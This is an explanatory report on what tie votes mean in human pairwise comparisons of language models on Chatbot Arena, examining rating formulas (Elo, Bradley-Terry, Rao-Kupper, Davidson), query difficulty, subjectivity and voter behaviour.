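# Query difficulty, subjectivity and ties in human comparisons of language models

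## How votes on pairs of answers become a leaderboard

Large language models are AI systems that write text in reply to a user's query. Many queries, such as requests for a cover letter or advice about a quarrel, have no answer key, so researchers and companies often rank the models by human comparison. A person reads two models' answers to the same query and votes for the better one. A leaderboard combines many of these votes into a rating, which is a single number for each model.

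A vote that neither answer is better is a tie, and ties are common enough that how a leaderboard treats them affects its scores. Researchers disagree about what ties mean. The two models may be about equally good. The query may have been so easy, or its one right answer so obvious, that any decent model would get it. Or the voter may have seen no difference worth a vote. Judging between these explanations requires knowing how votes are collected and how scores are calculated from them.

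### A battle from query to vote

The best-known platform of this kind started in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research collective LMSYS. It moved to its own site in September 2024, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). It then took the name LMArena, became a company, and has been called Arena since January 2026. Research papers use all three names. By 2025, LMArena counted over 400 models and tens of millions of battles, which are comparisons between two anonymous models.

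A battle begins when a user types a query, which can be about anything because there is no preset list. The site sends the query to two models and shows their answers side by side with the models' names hidden. Users can vote for answer A or answer B or, if they are unsure, choose "tie" or "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). Users who cannot choose yet may also keep chatting with both models until they prefer one. Few seem to do this for long, since conversations in the paper's data averaged 1.3 turns. After the vote the site reveals the names, and two new models answer the next query, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking.

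The four options seem not to have changed. LMArena told users in 2025 that they might find two answers tied or both below their standards, and Botnation, a chatbot vendor, listed the same four options in July 2026.

A vote for A or B is a decisive vote. A both-bad vote rejects both answers, while a tie vote can mean that both are excellent. Analysts often pool the two, so a tie rate (the share of battles that end in a tie) means little unless one knows whether it includes both-bad votes. LMArena users are neither paid nor pressured to vote when they are unsure, so some presumably close the page without voting when there is no clear winner, and the tie rate leaves those battles out.

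Some pairs of models are also deliberately compared more often than others. Chiang and colleagues concentrated votes on pairs of similar strength, because their order is hardest to establish. LMArena later gave extra battles to new models and to the models with the most votes in their favour. If closely matched models tie more often, these choices raise the overall tie rate above what random pairing would produce.

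### From votes to ratings

The ratings come from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each model a single number for its strength, say a for model A and b for model B. The probability that A wins a battle against B is then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The probability that A wins depends only on the difference between the two models' strengths. It is 50% when the strengths are equal, 73% when A is one unit ahead, and 88% when A is two units ahead. To estimate each model's strength, a computer searches for the values that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Chiang and colleagues also weight the battles so that pairs that meet often do not dominate the result.

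Before this, Chatbot Arena used the Elo system, familiar from chess. Elo has the same curve on a different scale. If R_A and R_B are the two ratings, A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

so a rating gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. What sets Elo apart is that it takes the battles one at a time, in order, and corrects the ratings after each:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S − E_A)

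Here S is A's actual score, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that sets the step size. B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. A model's rating rises when it does better than the rating predicted, and an unexpected win raises it more than an expected one.

Chiang and colleagues replaced Elo with Bradley-Terry scores because these are better suited to statistical estimation. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) write in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that, if a true value exists, a score computed from all the votes together converges to it, but a score updated after each vote does not. LMArena has since published the code behind its leaderboards as a package, Arena-Rank, which can fit a basic Bradley-Terry model to the platform's public data. Elo is still easier to work through by hand.

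### Half credit

Neither Bradley-Terry nor Elo assigns a probability to ties, because A's and B's chances of winning add up to one. Statisticians have extended Bradley-Terry with a parameter that sets how likely ties are at a given rating gap. A simpler method is to count a tie as half a win for each model, so S in the Elo formula becomes 0.5.

Suppose A has a rating of 1200, B has 1100, and K is 10. The 100-point gap gives A an expected score of 0.64. One battle can then end in three ways:

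| Outcome | A's change | New rating of A | New rating of B | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 10 × (1 − 0.64) = +3.6 | 1203.6 | 1096.4 | 107.2 |
| Tie | 10 × (0.5 − 0.64) = −1.4 | 1198.6 | 1101.4 | 97.2 |
| B wins | 10 × (0 − 0.64) = −6.4 | 1193.6 | 1106.4 | 87.2 |

A loses points for the tie, although nobody judged its answer worse, because its expected score was 0.64 and a tie counts as only 0.5. When two models have different ratings, the stronger one's expected score is above 0.5, so a tie always lowers its rating and raises the weaker one's. A tie between models with equal ratings changes neither rating.

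*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Chatbot Arena's update for a tie as a win update and a loss update applied together. A's rating changes by K(1 − E_A) + K(0 − E_A), which is twice the half-credit step and in the same direction. Both-bad votes seem to have been treated the same way as other ties. A snippet of rating code in *Human level representation?*, a Hugging Face discussion opened by ehalit, assigns a score of 0.5 to both "tie" and "tie (bothbad)", so the ratings did not distinguish two useless answers from two superb ones.

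Counting each tie as half a win for both models also narrows the gap between their ratings when a computer fits all the votes at once. Suppose models A and B meet in 100 battles, of which A wins 50, B wins 20 and 30 end in ties. Without the ties, A wins 50 of 70 battles, or 71%, and the fitted gap is 159 points on the Elo scale. With ties counted as half a win, A scores 65 out of 100 and the gap shrinks to 108 points.

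Counting each tie as half a win for both models multiplies the winner's lead, meaning its share minus one half, by one minus the tie rate. If p is model A's share of the decisive votes and t is the tie rate, A's share under half credit is (1 − t)p + t/2, which differs from one half by (1 − t)(p − 1/2). *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) measured the lead on Chatbot Arena votes both ways. The tenth-percentile lead among model pairs fell from 0.133 without ties to 0.105 with half credit. This 21% drop is about what the formula gives for a tie rate of 21%. Whether ties should affect ratings at all is contested.

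### How common ties are

Published figures for how often voters declare a tie differ by a factor of about three. Tang and colleagues examined three sets of battles from Chatbot Arena: 106,000 among 55 text models, 24,000 among 13 models that search the web, and 30,000 among 17 models that answer questions about images. Roughly 30 to 40% of the battles in each set were ties, and the two sides won about equal shares of the rest. Other counts of Chatbot Arena data put the tie rate above a third, but Lee reports a median of 11.4%.

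The figures differ partly because they measure different things. Tang and colleagues give a share of all battles. Lee computed a tie rate for each pair of models and took the median, using only pairs with at least 200 decisive votes. Lee's main analysis has just 34 such pairs, most of them lopsided, with the stronger model taking 82% of the decisive votes in the median pair. The tie analysis uses the same threshold but perhaps not quite the same pairs, since its tenth-percentile lead is 0.133 and the one in the main text is 0.082. The threshold also favours pairs that seldom tie. A pair with 300 battles and a 10% tie rate has 270 decisive votes and is included, but at a 40% tie rate it would have 180 and be excluded.

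This cannot be the full explanation, however. Nine in ten of Lee's well-sampled pairs, lopsided or not, had a tie rate below 22.9%. Among pairs whose decisive votes split almost evenly, the median tie rate was 21.1%, which is lower than the overall tie rate in any of the three sets that Tang and colleagues used.

The treatment of both-bad votes could account for much of the remaining difference. Tang and colleagues allow only three outcomes (win, loss and tie), so they must either have counted both-bad votes as ties or discarded them, but they do not state which. Lee does not define a tie for the Chatbot Arena data either, but lists "Tie" and "Both Bad" as separate kinds of vote to discard from another dataset, on computer code. If Lee's 11.4% covers only plain ties and the 30 to 40% covers both kinds of vote, the two figures may be nearly compatible.

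The votes may also come from different years. Lee does not name the data release behind the tie figures, but some of the model pairs in that study also appear in human votes on MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions from 2023, which suggests that the models are early ones. The text models in the study by Tang and colleagues include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both from 2024. Later models might tie more often if more of them can handle an ordinary query, but the two papers do not give enough detail to separate this from the other causes. It would be wrong to treat either figure as *the* tie rate of Chatbot Arena. The tie rate also affects the ratings. If each tie counts as half a win for both models, a model keeps 89% of the lead it would have with ties dropped when 11% of votes are ties, and 65% when 35% are.

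### Ties and split votes

Two models can also get equal totals without any ties. Suppose ten people compare the same two answers, one from model A and one from model B, and a tie counts as half a win for each model. All ten might be indifferent and vote for a tie, or five might prefer A's answer and five B's, which is a split vote. In both cases, each model gets 5 out of 10, and a Bradley-Terry fit to the votes gives them equal ratings.

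Elo gives nearly the same result. If both models start with the same rating, ten ties leave their ratings unchanged. With K at 10, five wins for A followed by five losses leave A about three points below its starting rating, a difference due only to the order of the votes.

But the two situations are very different for anyone choosing a model. The ten indifferent people would be content with either model, whereas after a split vote, any single choice for the whole group gives half of them the answer they liked less. The raw votes record this difference because a tie has its own label, but it is lost when each tie is counted as half a win for each model. Dropping the ties preserves the difference to some extent, since the split vote still counts as five against five while the indifferent voters leave no data.

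The platform rarely collects more than one vote on the same two answers. Users bring their own queries, and Lee found that among the well-sampled model pairs, over 99.9% of the combinations of query and model pair had received a single vote. An even record between models A and B therefore comes from votes on many different queries. It may mean that people with different tastes disagreed, or that A is better at some tasks and B at others, and the vote totals are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

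Inconsistent use of the word "tie" adds to the confusion. Lee uses "near-tie" for a pair of models whose decisive votes come within ten percentage points of an even split, which does not directly measure how often people pressed the tie button. Arena calls two models tied on its leaderboard when their plausible ranges of ranks overlap. This can happen because too few people have voted on them, even if every vote was decisive.

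## Three explanations of a tie

A person who votes for a tie is judging two answers to one query, but a leaderboard treats the vote as a judgment of two models. Whether it should depends on why the person voted that way. The cause may lie in the models, the query or the voter. A single tie can have all three causes, but over many battles each cause would make the tie rate depend on something different.

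### Nearly equal models

People cannot perceive differences below a certain size. Someone who tastes two cups of tea with slightly different amounts of sugar may honestly report that they are equally sweet. The statisticians Rao and Kupper built this limit into the Bradley-Terry model in 1967. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes their reasoning that a judge whose "sense of perception is not sharp enough" may have no real preference, so the model needs a "threshold of sensory perception". If the perceived difference is smaller than the threshold, the judge declares a tie.

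Let d be A's strength minus B's, on the same scale as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and let η (eta) be the threshold. Rao and Kupper's probabilities are then

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(η − d))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(η + d))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

The perceived difference varies around d from battle to battle, so models of unequal strength can still tie, but less often than equally strong ones. Setting η to zero gives the plain Bradley-Terry model.

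TrueSkill, a rating system originally used to match players on Xbox Live, works in much the same way. As Tang and colleagues describe it, each model's performance in a battle is a random value drawn from a bell curve centered on its skill. The battle is a tie when the two performances differ by less than a fixed amount, called the draw margin.

Davidson reached a different formula in 1970 by starting from a rule about choices. If A is ten times as likely as B to win when ties are impossible, Davidson wanted A to stay ten times as likely when voters can also choose a tie. Rao and Kupper's formula breaks this rule. With a threshold of 0.69, for example, odds of 10 to 1 become 17.5 to 1. Davidson instead made the probability of a tie proportional to the square root of the product of the two winning probabilities, which gives

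P(tie) = ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν)

The rest of the probability goes to A and B in the ratio e^d to 1. The tie parameter ν (nu) has the same role as the threshold, and ν = 0 means no ties.

Both formulas make ties most common when the rating gap is zero. If equally strong models tie in a third of their battles, the predicted tie rates at larger gaps are:

| Rating gap (Elo points) | 0 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
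|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 33% | 31% | 25% | 12% | 1% |
| Davidson | 33% | 32% | 30% | 22% | 9% |

The tie rate falls slowly at first, by only one or two percentage points over a gap of 100 points, so a fair test of this explanation needs pairs of models that are far apart. If the models in most pairs are within 100 points of each other, the tie rate will look flat even if Rao, Kupper and Davidson are correct.

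Davidson's formula also gives half credit some theoretical support. When every item meets every other equally often, the formula ranks them in the same order as a points table that awards two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss, as Yan (2014) notes in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*. Half credit divides those points by two, so it produces the same ranking.

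The threshold explanation fits some results of a student survey but not others. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) uses the choices of 303 students in Vienna between pairs of universities for a semester abroad. London beat Stockholm by 250 to 34, and 19 students had no preference. Barcelona beat Milan by only 132 to 104, and 67 had no preference. A threshold predicts this increase in ties when two options are closer in popularity. But St. Gallen and Barcelona were closer still, at 144 to 134, and only 25 students had no preference.

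The same could happen with language models, because two models with equal ratings may still answer a particular query very differently. Near-equality explains ties best if the models differ by roughly the same small amount in every battle.

Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fitted both formulas to Chatbot Arena votes and found that using one tie parameter for all pairs gave errors of more than 10% on ties. The fit was far better when they let each model contribute to the tie parameter of its pairs, so something besides the rating gap affects how often models tie. Someone who thinks that ties reflect near-equality can still accept this as a refinement, and can also point to Lee's finding that near-even pairs tie more often than lopsided ones.

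### Undemanding queries

Tang and colleagues question whether a tie reflects "skill parity". They conjecture that ties are "more indicative of query difficulty", because two models are more likely to succeed equally when the query is very easy. They similarly suggest that objective queries lead to more ties, because two models are more likely to arrive at the same answer.

Two language models can tie because the question is trivial for both, however much their abilities differ. The usual comparison with chess obscures this. In chess, a player's good moves make the opponent's task harder, so a draw against a strong player is an achievement. Language models in a battle don't interact. They answer the same question separately, like two students sitting the same exam.

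Tang and colleagues give no formula for their hypothesis, but a standard model of examinations makes it more precise. The Rasch model, from 1960, gives each test-taker an ability θ (theta) and each question a difficulty b. The probability of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

so a test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies this formula to language models, with benchmark questions as the examination.

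Suppose that a battle is a tie when both models succeed or both fail, and that the voter picks the successful model when only one succeeds. Suppose also that, at a given difficulty, one model's success has no bearing on the other's. Model A has ability 1 and model B has ability 0. On a very easy query, with difficulty −3, A succeeds 98.2% of the time and B 95.3%. Both succeed in 0.982 × 0.953 = 93.5% of battles, and both fail in 0.1%, so about 94% are ties. The same calculation at other difficulties gives:

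| Difficulty | A succeeds | B succeeds | Both succeed | Both fail | All ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 98% | 95% | 93.5% | 0.1% | 93.6% |
| −1 | 88% | 73% | 64.4% | 3.2% | 67.6% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 23.5% | 23.5% | 47.0% |
| 2 | 27% | 12% | 3.2% | 64.4% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 93.5% | 93.6% |

The gap between the models is one unit in every row, or about 174 Elo points, but the tie rate ranges from 47% to 94%. Changing the gap has much less effect. On a query whose difficulty is midway between the two abilities, the tie rate is 50% when the models are equal, 47% when they are one unit apart and 39% when they are two units apart. If battles work anything like this, a tie mostly reflects how hard the query was.

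The decisive votes, however, still follow Bradley-Terry. Among battles in which exactly one model succeeds, the odds that it is A are

P(A succeeds) × P(B fails) / [P(B succeeds) × P(A fails)] = e^(θ_A − θ_B)

The difficulty cancels out, so A wins 73% of the decisive votes in every row of the table. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) credits this derivation to Andrich (1978). One can therefore accept how a leaderboard treats wins and losses and still doubt how it treats ties.

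#### Two successes or two failures

The tie rate forms a U when plotted against query difficulty, but only if the analysis pools two kinds of tie. On easy queries both answers are good, and on very hard ones both are bad. Chatbot Arena has a separate button for each case. If people voted exactly as in the model, plain ties would fall from 93.5% to 0.1% as queries became harder, and both-bad votes would rise by the same amount.

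Pooling plain ties with both-bad votes can nearly double the tie rate. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena battles from May 2023 to August 2024, of which 18.7% were plain ties and 17.0% were both-bad votes. The total, 35.7%, is near the middle of the 30 to 40% that Tang and colleagues reported for ties in their datasets, which suggests that they pooled the two. If so, their hypothesis is incomplete, because they mention extra ties only for very easy queries, and the success model predicts them for very hard queries too.

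In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined the effects of the query and the rating gap. They trained a language model to estimate how strong each model would be on a given query. In one version, the trained model also estimates a tie parameter for the query, so that two models with the same rating gap tie more often on some queries than on others.

Another version treats both-bad votes separately. It measures strength on a query against an imaginary bad model whose strength is zero, and the probability of a both-bad vote is

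P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + e^(strength of A) + e^(strength of B))

Two models that each have strength 2 on a query would get both-bad votes 6% of the time, and two models with strength −2 would get them 79% of the time. The rate of both-bad votes for two equal models can therefore vary widely, depending on whether they are good or bad at what the user asked.

#### Failures that go together

The success model leaves out differences in length and clarity between two correct answers. Voters may well prefer one answer because of these differences, so real tie rates on easy queries should be far below 94%.

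The assumption of independent failures is also doubtful. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard, the models chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models agreed more often, even when their architectures differed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%.

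These percentages show that models make the same mistakes when they fail, but not whether they fail on the same questions. The Colombian test also provides some evidence that they do. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%. If the models' failures were unrelated, the majority would usually do better than any single model.

Shared failures raise the tie rate at every difficulty. In the extreme case, A solves every query that B solves and some others. The tie rate at difficulty 0.5 then rises from 47% to 76%, and A wins all the decisive votes. If both models give the same wrong answer, a voter who does not know the right one has little reason to prefer either.

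#### One right answer, or a matter of taste

Another explanation is how subjective the query is. Tang and colleagues suggest that highly objective queries tend to produce exact matches, and that creative tasks may provoke stronger reactions. For example, two correct answers to a question about the boiling point of ethanol contain the same number, while two excellent poems about autumn may not share a line. A voter can also prefer one poem to another without looking anything up. When tastes differ, votes should split between the two answers, with few ties.

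Having one right answer should increase ties mainly when the query is easy enough for both models to get right. If only one model solves a hard mathematics problem, a competent voter has good reason to choose that model. Easy queries often have one right answer, so researchers have to rate difficulty and subjectivity separately to learn which one affects ties.

Models may not differ much on creative tasks. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' responses to such tasks resemble one another much more than people's responses do. Still, similar poems are rarely identical, and a reader may prefer one because of a small difference in tone.

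### Voters who saw no difference worth a vote

Rao and Kupper's threshold is a property of the judge. According to Yan, a tie can arise when the items do not differ in quality or when the judge cannot detect the difference. The formula has one tie parameter for both situations, so a high tie rate could mean that the answers were alike, or that voters did not notice or care how they differed. Whether voters noticed or cared may depend on what they were looking for, how much work the comparison took, and whether they were able to judge.

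#### The criterion

How often people declare a tie depends heavily on the criterion they are judging. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States chat with pairs of anonymous models and then compare them in five respects. Ties made up 10% of the judgments of which model was the overall winner, but 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety, even though the people, models and conversations were the same.

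The researchers offer two explanations for the 65%. Models may have become about equally safe, or people may have been unable to assess safety from these conversations. Both seem plausible because participants chose their own topics, and popular ones such as sport and cooking rarely give a model the chance to respond unethically.

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, found a similar pattern in 2,205 comparisons across seven languages. Ties made up 13.8% of judgments on overall quality, 38.4% on naturalness, 42.7% on relevance, 72.4% on truthfulness and 94.6% on safety. Neither study included an option to rate both answers as bad, so some of these ties may come from people who disliked both.

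Chatbot Arena voters decide which answer is better by their own criteria. A voter who cares only about correctness will call two correct answers a tie, while one who also cares about style may prefer one of them. The overall verdict has the lowest tie rate in both studies, presumably because a difference in any respect can decide it. But Chatbot Arena voters don't have to consider every respect before voting.

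#### Effort and ability

Some comparisons take a lot of work. Annotators in the study by Mikhailov and colleagues earned about $25 an hour, checked facts where necessary, wrote a reason for each judgment and took 12 minutes per comparison on average. A volunteer on Chatbot Arena who receives two long answers about tax law may not want to spend that long. It is quicker to vote for a tie, choose the answer that looks better or close the page.

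The paid studies do not show how much effort matters. Their tie rates for overall quality, 10% and 13.8%, are lower than the 18.7% for plain ties on Chatbot Arena. This is consistent with careful people finding more differences, but the studies also used different models and queries. Even 12 minutes of checking will not break a tie on truthfulness if both answers are true, and Mikhailov's annotators still declared ties in nearly three-quarters of their truthfulness judgments.

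Inability to judge is harder to connect with ties, because people who cannot tell which answer is correct may choose on some other basis. Petrova and colleagues cite work by Hosking and colleagues, who found that people giving feedback put too little weight on factual errors and favour assertive answers. A voter who misses an error may vote for the more confident answer instead of declaring a tie. Lack of expertise leads to a tie only if the voter is also not swayed by tone, length and layout, or admits not knowing.

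#### Differences between voters

If ties depend on voters, different people should declare them at different rates. Cattelan explains that statistical models can allow for this by giving judges different thresholds for declaring a tie, and some evidence suggests that these thresholds do differ. Petrova and colleagues found that the tie rate for the overall winner rose from 9.7% among people aged 18 to 34 to 12.5% among those aged 55 and over.

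The differences between languages in Mikhailov's study are much larger. Ties in naturalness ranged from 2.5% in Hindi to 95.1% in French, although annotators in both languages saw translations of the same 20 queries. The models wrote new answers in each language, so some of this difference may come from the answers themselves. But the study had only 15 annotators for seven languages, so the habits of one or two people could explain much of it.

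*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) has more direct evidence, because several people judged the same answers. Five annotators compared 120 pairs. When two annotators disagreed about a pair, one had declared a tie and the other had picked a side 63% of the time, close to the 67% expected if they had chosen among the three verdicts at random. The stronger evidence is that when both picked a side, they usually picked the same one. Their agreement in those cases, corrected for chance, averaged 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The annotators seem to have disagreed less about which answer was better than about whether the difference was large enough to matter.

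Both-bad votes depend on another standard, how good an answer must be for the voter to accept it. In the model that Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose, a voter rejects both answers when neither meets this standard. Their data suggest that the standard rose over time. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of both-bad votes grew by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of plain ties did not change. An analysis that pools the two kinds of vote would show a rising tie rate for these pairs, and the main cause would be voters' rising standards.

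### How indifference can look like the other causes

Chen, Zheng and Zhu's acceptance level and Rao and Kupper's threshold can be combined into one rule. The voter forms an impression of each answer's quality. If neither answer is acceptable, the voter chooses "both are bad". If at least one is acceptable but the difference in quality is below the threshold, the voter chooses "tie". Otherwise the voter picks the better answer. Similar models make the difference small on average, an easy query makes it small in a particular battle, and a hurried or indifferent voter has a higher threshold, so any of the three can lead to a "tie" vote.

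Indifference can produce the same pattern of ties as near-equality. Models with similar ratings probably write answers of similar quality more often, and those answers take the most effort to tell apart. If voters give up on close comparisons, ties will concentrate among closely rated models even when a more careful reader would have found one answer better in most of the battles.

A tie caused by the voter can also look like an effect of the query. Someone who types "hello" to try out the site has little reason to compare two greetings, so a tie is as much a sign of boredom as of two good answers. Someone who cannot follow a proof may declare a tie even though only one of the proofs is valid. If both answers had failed, voters should choose "both bad", whereas a voter who cannot judge seems more likely to choose a plain tie. Objective queries may produce more ties either because the answers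 match or because people who want a fact stop reading once they have it.

A tie can also mean that the voter found the two responses similar. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) had pairs of annotators compare mathematical proofs on five dimensions. When two proofs were similar on a dimension, both annotators independently recorded a tie, and the paper concludes that ties "mostly indicate closeness rather than indecision". This conclusion rests on a reading of individual cases, and annotators with a list of dimensions to assess are likely to be more attentive than casual visitors to a website. It also concerns how close two proofs are, which may be weak evidence of how close the models that wrote them are in general.

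The clearest way to separate indifference from the other causes would be to show the same two answers to several people, or to ask the same person about different criteria. If the tie rate changed, neither the models nor the query could be the reason. Chatbot Arena rarely collects more than one vote on the same answers, so researchers who use its data have to rely mostly on how ties vary with the rating gap and the query. On those, the explanations predict the following:

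| Explanation | Rating gap | Difficulty | Subjectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models are nearly equal | Most ties at a zero gap, with a slow decline at first | No effect among pairs with the same gap | No effect among pairs with the same gap |
| The query was undemanding | Weak effect | Most plain ties on easy queries and most both-bad votes on very hard ones, so a U-shape if pooled | More ties when there is one right answer, especially an easy one, and fewer on matters of taste |
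| The voter saw no difference worth a vote | More ties at small gaps if voters give up on close calls | More plain ties on trivial queries and on those too hard to check | More ties if voters care only about correctness, and fewer if they have a taste to express |

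## Whether models with close ratings tie more often

If ties mean that two models are about equally good, models with close ratings should tie more often than models with distant ones. The two studies that checked this seem to disagree. Tang and colleagues found that the rating gap hardly affects how often models tie, while Lee found that ties concentrate among evenly matched pairs. Much of the disagreement may come from how far apart the models' ratings were in each study.

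### A nearly flat curve

For each of the 106,000 battles in their set of text models, Tang and colleagues recorded the gap between the two models' ratings and whether the vote was a tie. They sorted the battles by rating gap, divided them into bins by percentile and calculated a risk ratio for each bin. A risk ratio of 1 means that ties were as common in the bin as in the comparison group. If close ratings led to ties, the bins with the smallest gaps should have ratios well above 1.

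The ratios stayed close to 1 up to the 90th percentile of rating gaps. In the tenth of battles with the largest gaps, they were between 0.89 and 0.96. At an overall tie rate of 35%, the middle of the range in these datasets, about 31 to 34% of those battles would be ties. Tang and colleagues conclude that rating proximity has "no substantial connection to draw probability", and that query difficulty and subjectivity predict ties better.

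The drop in the top tenth is small but probably real. That bin has about 10,600 battles, so sampling error would move its risk ratio by only about 0.03 in either direction. Larger rating gaps therefore go with fewer ties, as the near-equality explanation predicts, but the effect may be too small for that explanation to be right.

### How flat the curve should be

Davidson's formula predicts a small effect too, because its tie rate falls slowly at first as the rating gap grows. If equally rated models tie in 35% of their battles, two models 200 points apart should still tie in 32%, even though the stronger one wins 76% of the decisive votes. How flat the curve should look therefore depends on how large the gaps were.

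Tang and colleagues give the gaps only as percentiles, so the top tenth could mean 150 points or 500. The table shows the risk ratios that Davidson's formula predicts for three possible spreads, assuming that gaps become rarer with size like one half of a bell curve:

| Average gap, all battles | Average gap, top tenth | Risk ratio, smallest tenth | Risk ratio, top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 130 points | 1.01 | 0.96 |
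| 100 points | 260 points | 1.04 | 0.86 |
| 200 points | 520 points | 1.16 | 0.59 |

The formula predicts the observed ratios of 0.89 to 0.96 when the average gap is roughly 50 to 90 points. If the average gap was in that range, the flat curve is no evidence against near-equality, but it is strong evidence against it if the gap was 200 points. Rao and Kupper's threshold makes ties decline faster as the gap grows, so their formula predicts the same ratios at an average gap of only about 30 to 55 points.

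### How far apart the paired models are

Chatbot Arena deliberately pairs models of similar strength more often, which keeps the rating gaps small. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to a later set of about 89,000 Arena comparisons among 52 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The ranking gave the actual winner a probability of 70% or more in only 10.3% of votes.

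If the ranking is well calibrated, a model it favours this strongly wins at least 70% of the time, so such battles were at most about 15% of the total. A 70% chance of winning corresponds to a gap of 147 points. The ranking counts ties as half a win for each model, which narrows the gaps. Without the ties, the same battles would have gaps of perhaps 190 points or more. Either way, about 85% of the battles were between models less than 200 points apart.

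In the same paper, Moondra and colleagues also compared votes without counting ties. They set the votes for one model in each pair against the votes for the other, and found that 72% of decisive votes cancelled out. The leading model in a pair therefore took about 64% of the decisive votes on average, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 100 points. According to the paper's abstract, nearly two-thirds cancelled, which would make the gap about 120 points. Both gap estimates are probably too high, because one model often gets ahead by chance when a pair has few votes.

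These shares are safer to use than the paper's conversions from points, which equate a 50-point gap with a 53% chance of winning. The usual Elo formula gives 57%.

Tang and colleagues used older votes, and the gaps between the models' ratings may have been wider then. But Chen and colleagues, in their study of voters' rising standards, estimate that an average model from the battles of August 2024 would score about 78% against an average one from May 2023, which corresponds to a gap of about 220 points. Davidson's formula still gives a tie rate of 31% at that gap. An average gap of 200 points between models on the site at the same time seems unlikely, since 15 months of progress produced only slightly more. If the average was nearer 100, the formula predicts a ratio of 0.86 in the top tenth, slightly below what Tang and colleagues observed.

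Overall ratings may also be a poor measure of how close two models are for a particular voter. Moondra and colleagues found much larger differences between models when they ranked them separately by language. Grok 4 was among the top five overall but last of 52 in votes on Afro-Asiatic languages. Two models with the same overall rating could therefore be far apart for someone writing in Arabic. This would flatten the curve of tie rate against rating gap, even if voters declared ties only when they found the models equally good. Some of the language groups are small, though, and a few dozen votes spread over so many models can produce extreme ratings by chance.

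### Why the gap cannot separate the explanations

Knowing the gaps exactly would still leave a problem, because the query explanation predicts almost the same curve. In the examination model described earlier, a battle is a tie when both models succeed or both fail. Let m be the average ability of the two models, d the difference between their abilities and b the difficulty of the query. The chances of the possible outcomes are then in these proportions:

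- only A succeeds: e^(d/2)
- only B succeeds: e^(−d/2)
- both succeed: e^(m − b)
- both fail: e^(b − m)

The probability of a tie is therefore

P(tie) = ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν), where ν = e^(m − b) + e^(b − m)

This is Davidson's formula, except that the tie parameter ν depends on the query. ν is smallest, at 2, when the difficulty equals the average ability of the two models, and it grows as the query becomes much easier or harder. On very easy queries ν is large, so the tie rate barely falls as the gap between the models' abilities widens.

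If ties reflect the query, closely rated models should therefore still tie slightly more often. A flat curve of tie rate against rating gap fits this explanation a little better, since easy queries flatten the curve, but the difference is too small to detect without knowing the gaps in points. The explanations differ much more clearly on what happens when the query changes and the gap stays the same.

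Davidson's formula also doesn't explain why equal models tie in 35% of their battles rather than 5% or 90%. It describes how the tie rate declines as the gap grows, but the rate at a zero gap comes from the data. Even if ties decline exactly as Davidson predicts, something other than the gap must explain why they are so common.

### Pairs that are further apart

Lee's data are better for detecting an effect of the rating gap, because the models' ratings are further apart. The median gap is about 265 points, and only a quarter of the pairs are closer than about 140 points.

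Models with close ratings tie more often in this data. The median tie rate among near-equal pairs is 21.1%, almost twice the median for all well-sampled pairs. Across pairs, Lee reports a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the stronger model's lead.

This decline is steeper than the formulas predict. The near-equal pairs are typically about 50 points apart. If pairs that far apart tie 21.1% of the time, the median pair should tie about 17% of the time under Davidson's formula and about 15% under Rao and Kupper's. The actual median is 11.4%.

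However, only six of the 34 pairs in Lee's main analysis have nearly equal ratings, so one or two unusual pairs could shift their median considerably. With 34 pairs, a correlation of −0.575 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.29 to −0.77, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain but its size is uncertain.

Pairs with a large rating gap may also tie less because they usually contain a weak model, which fails at queries that two good models would both have handled. If Lee counted only plain ties, as seems likely from the low rates, these failures would reduce the number of ties. A weak model both widens the pair's gap and lowers its average ability, and a simple correlation cannot separate their effects on ties.

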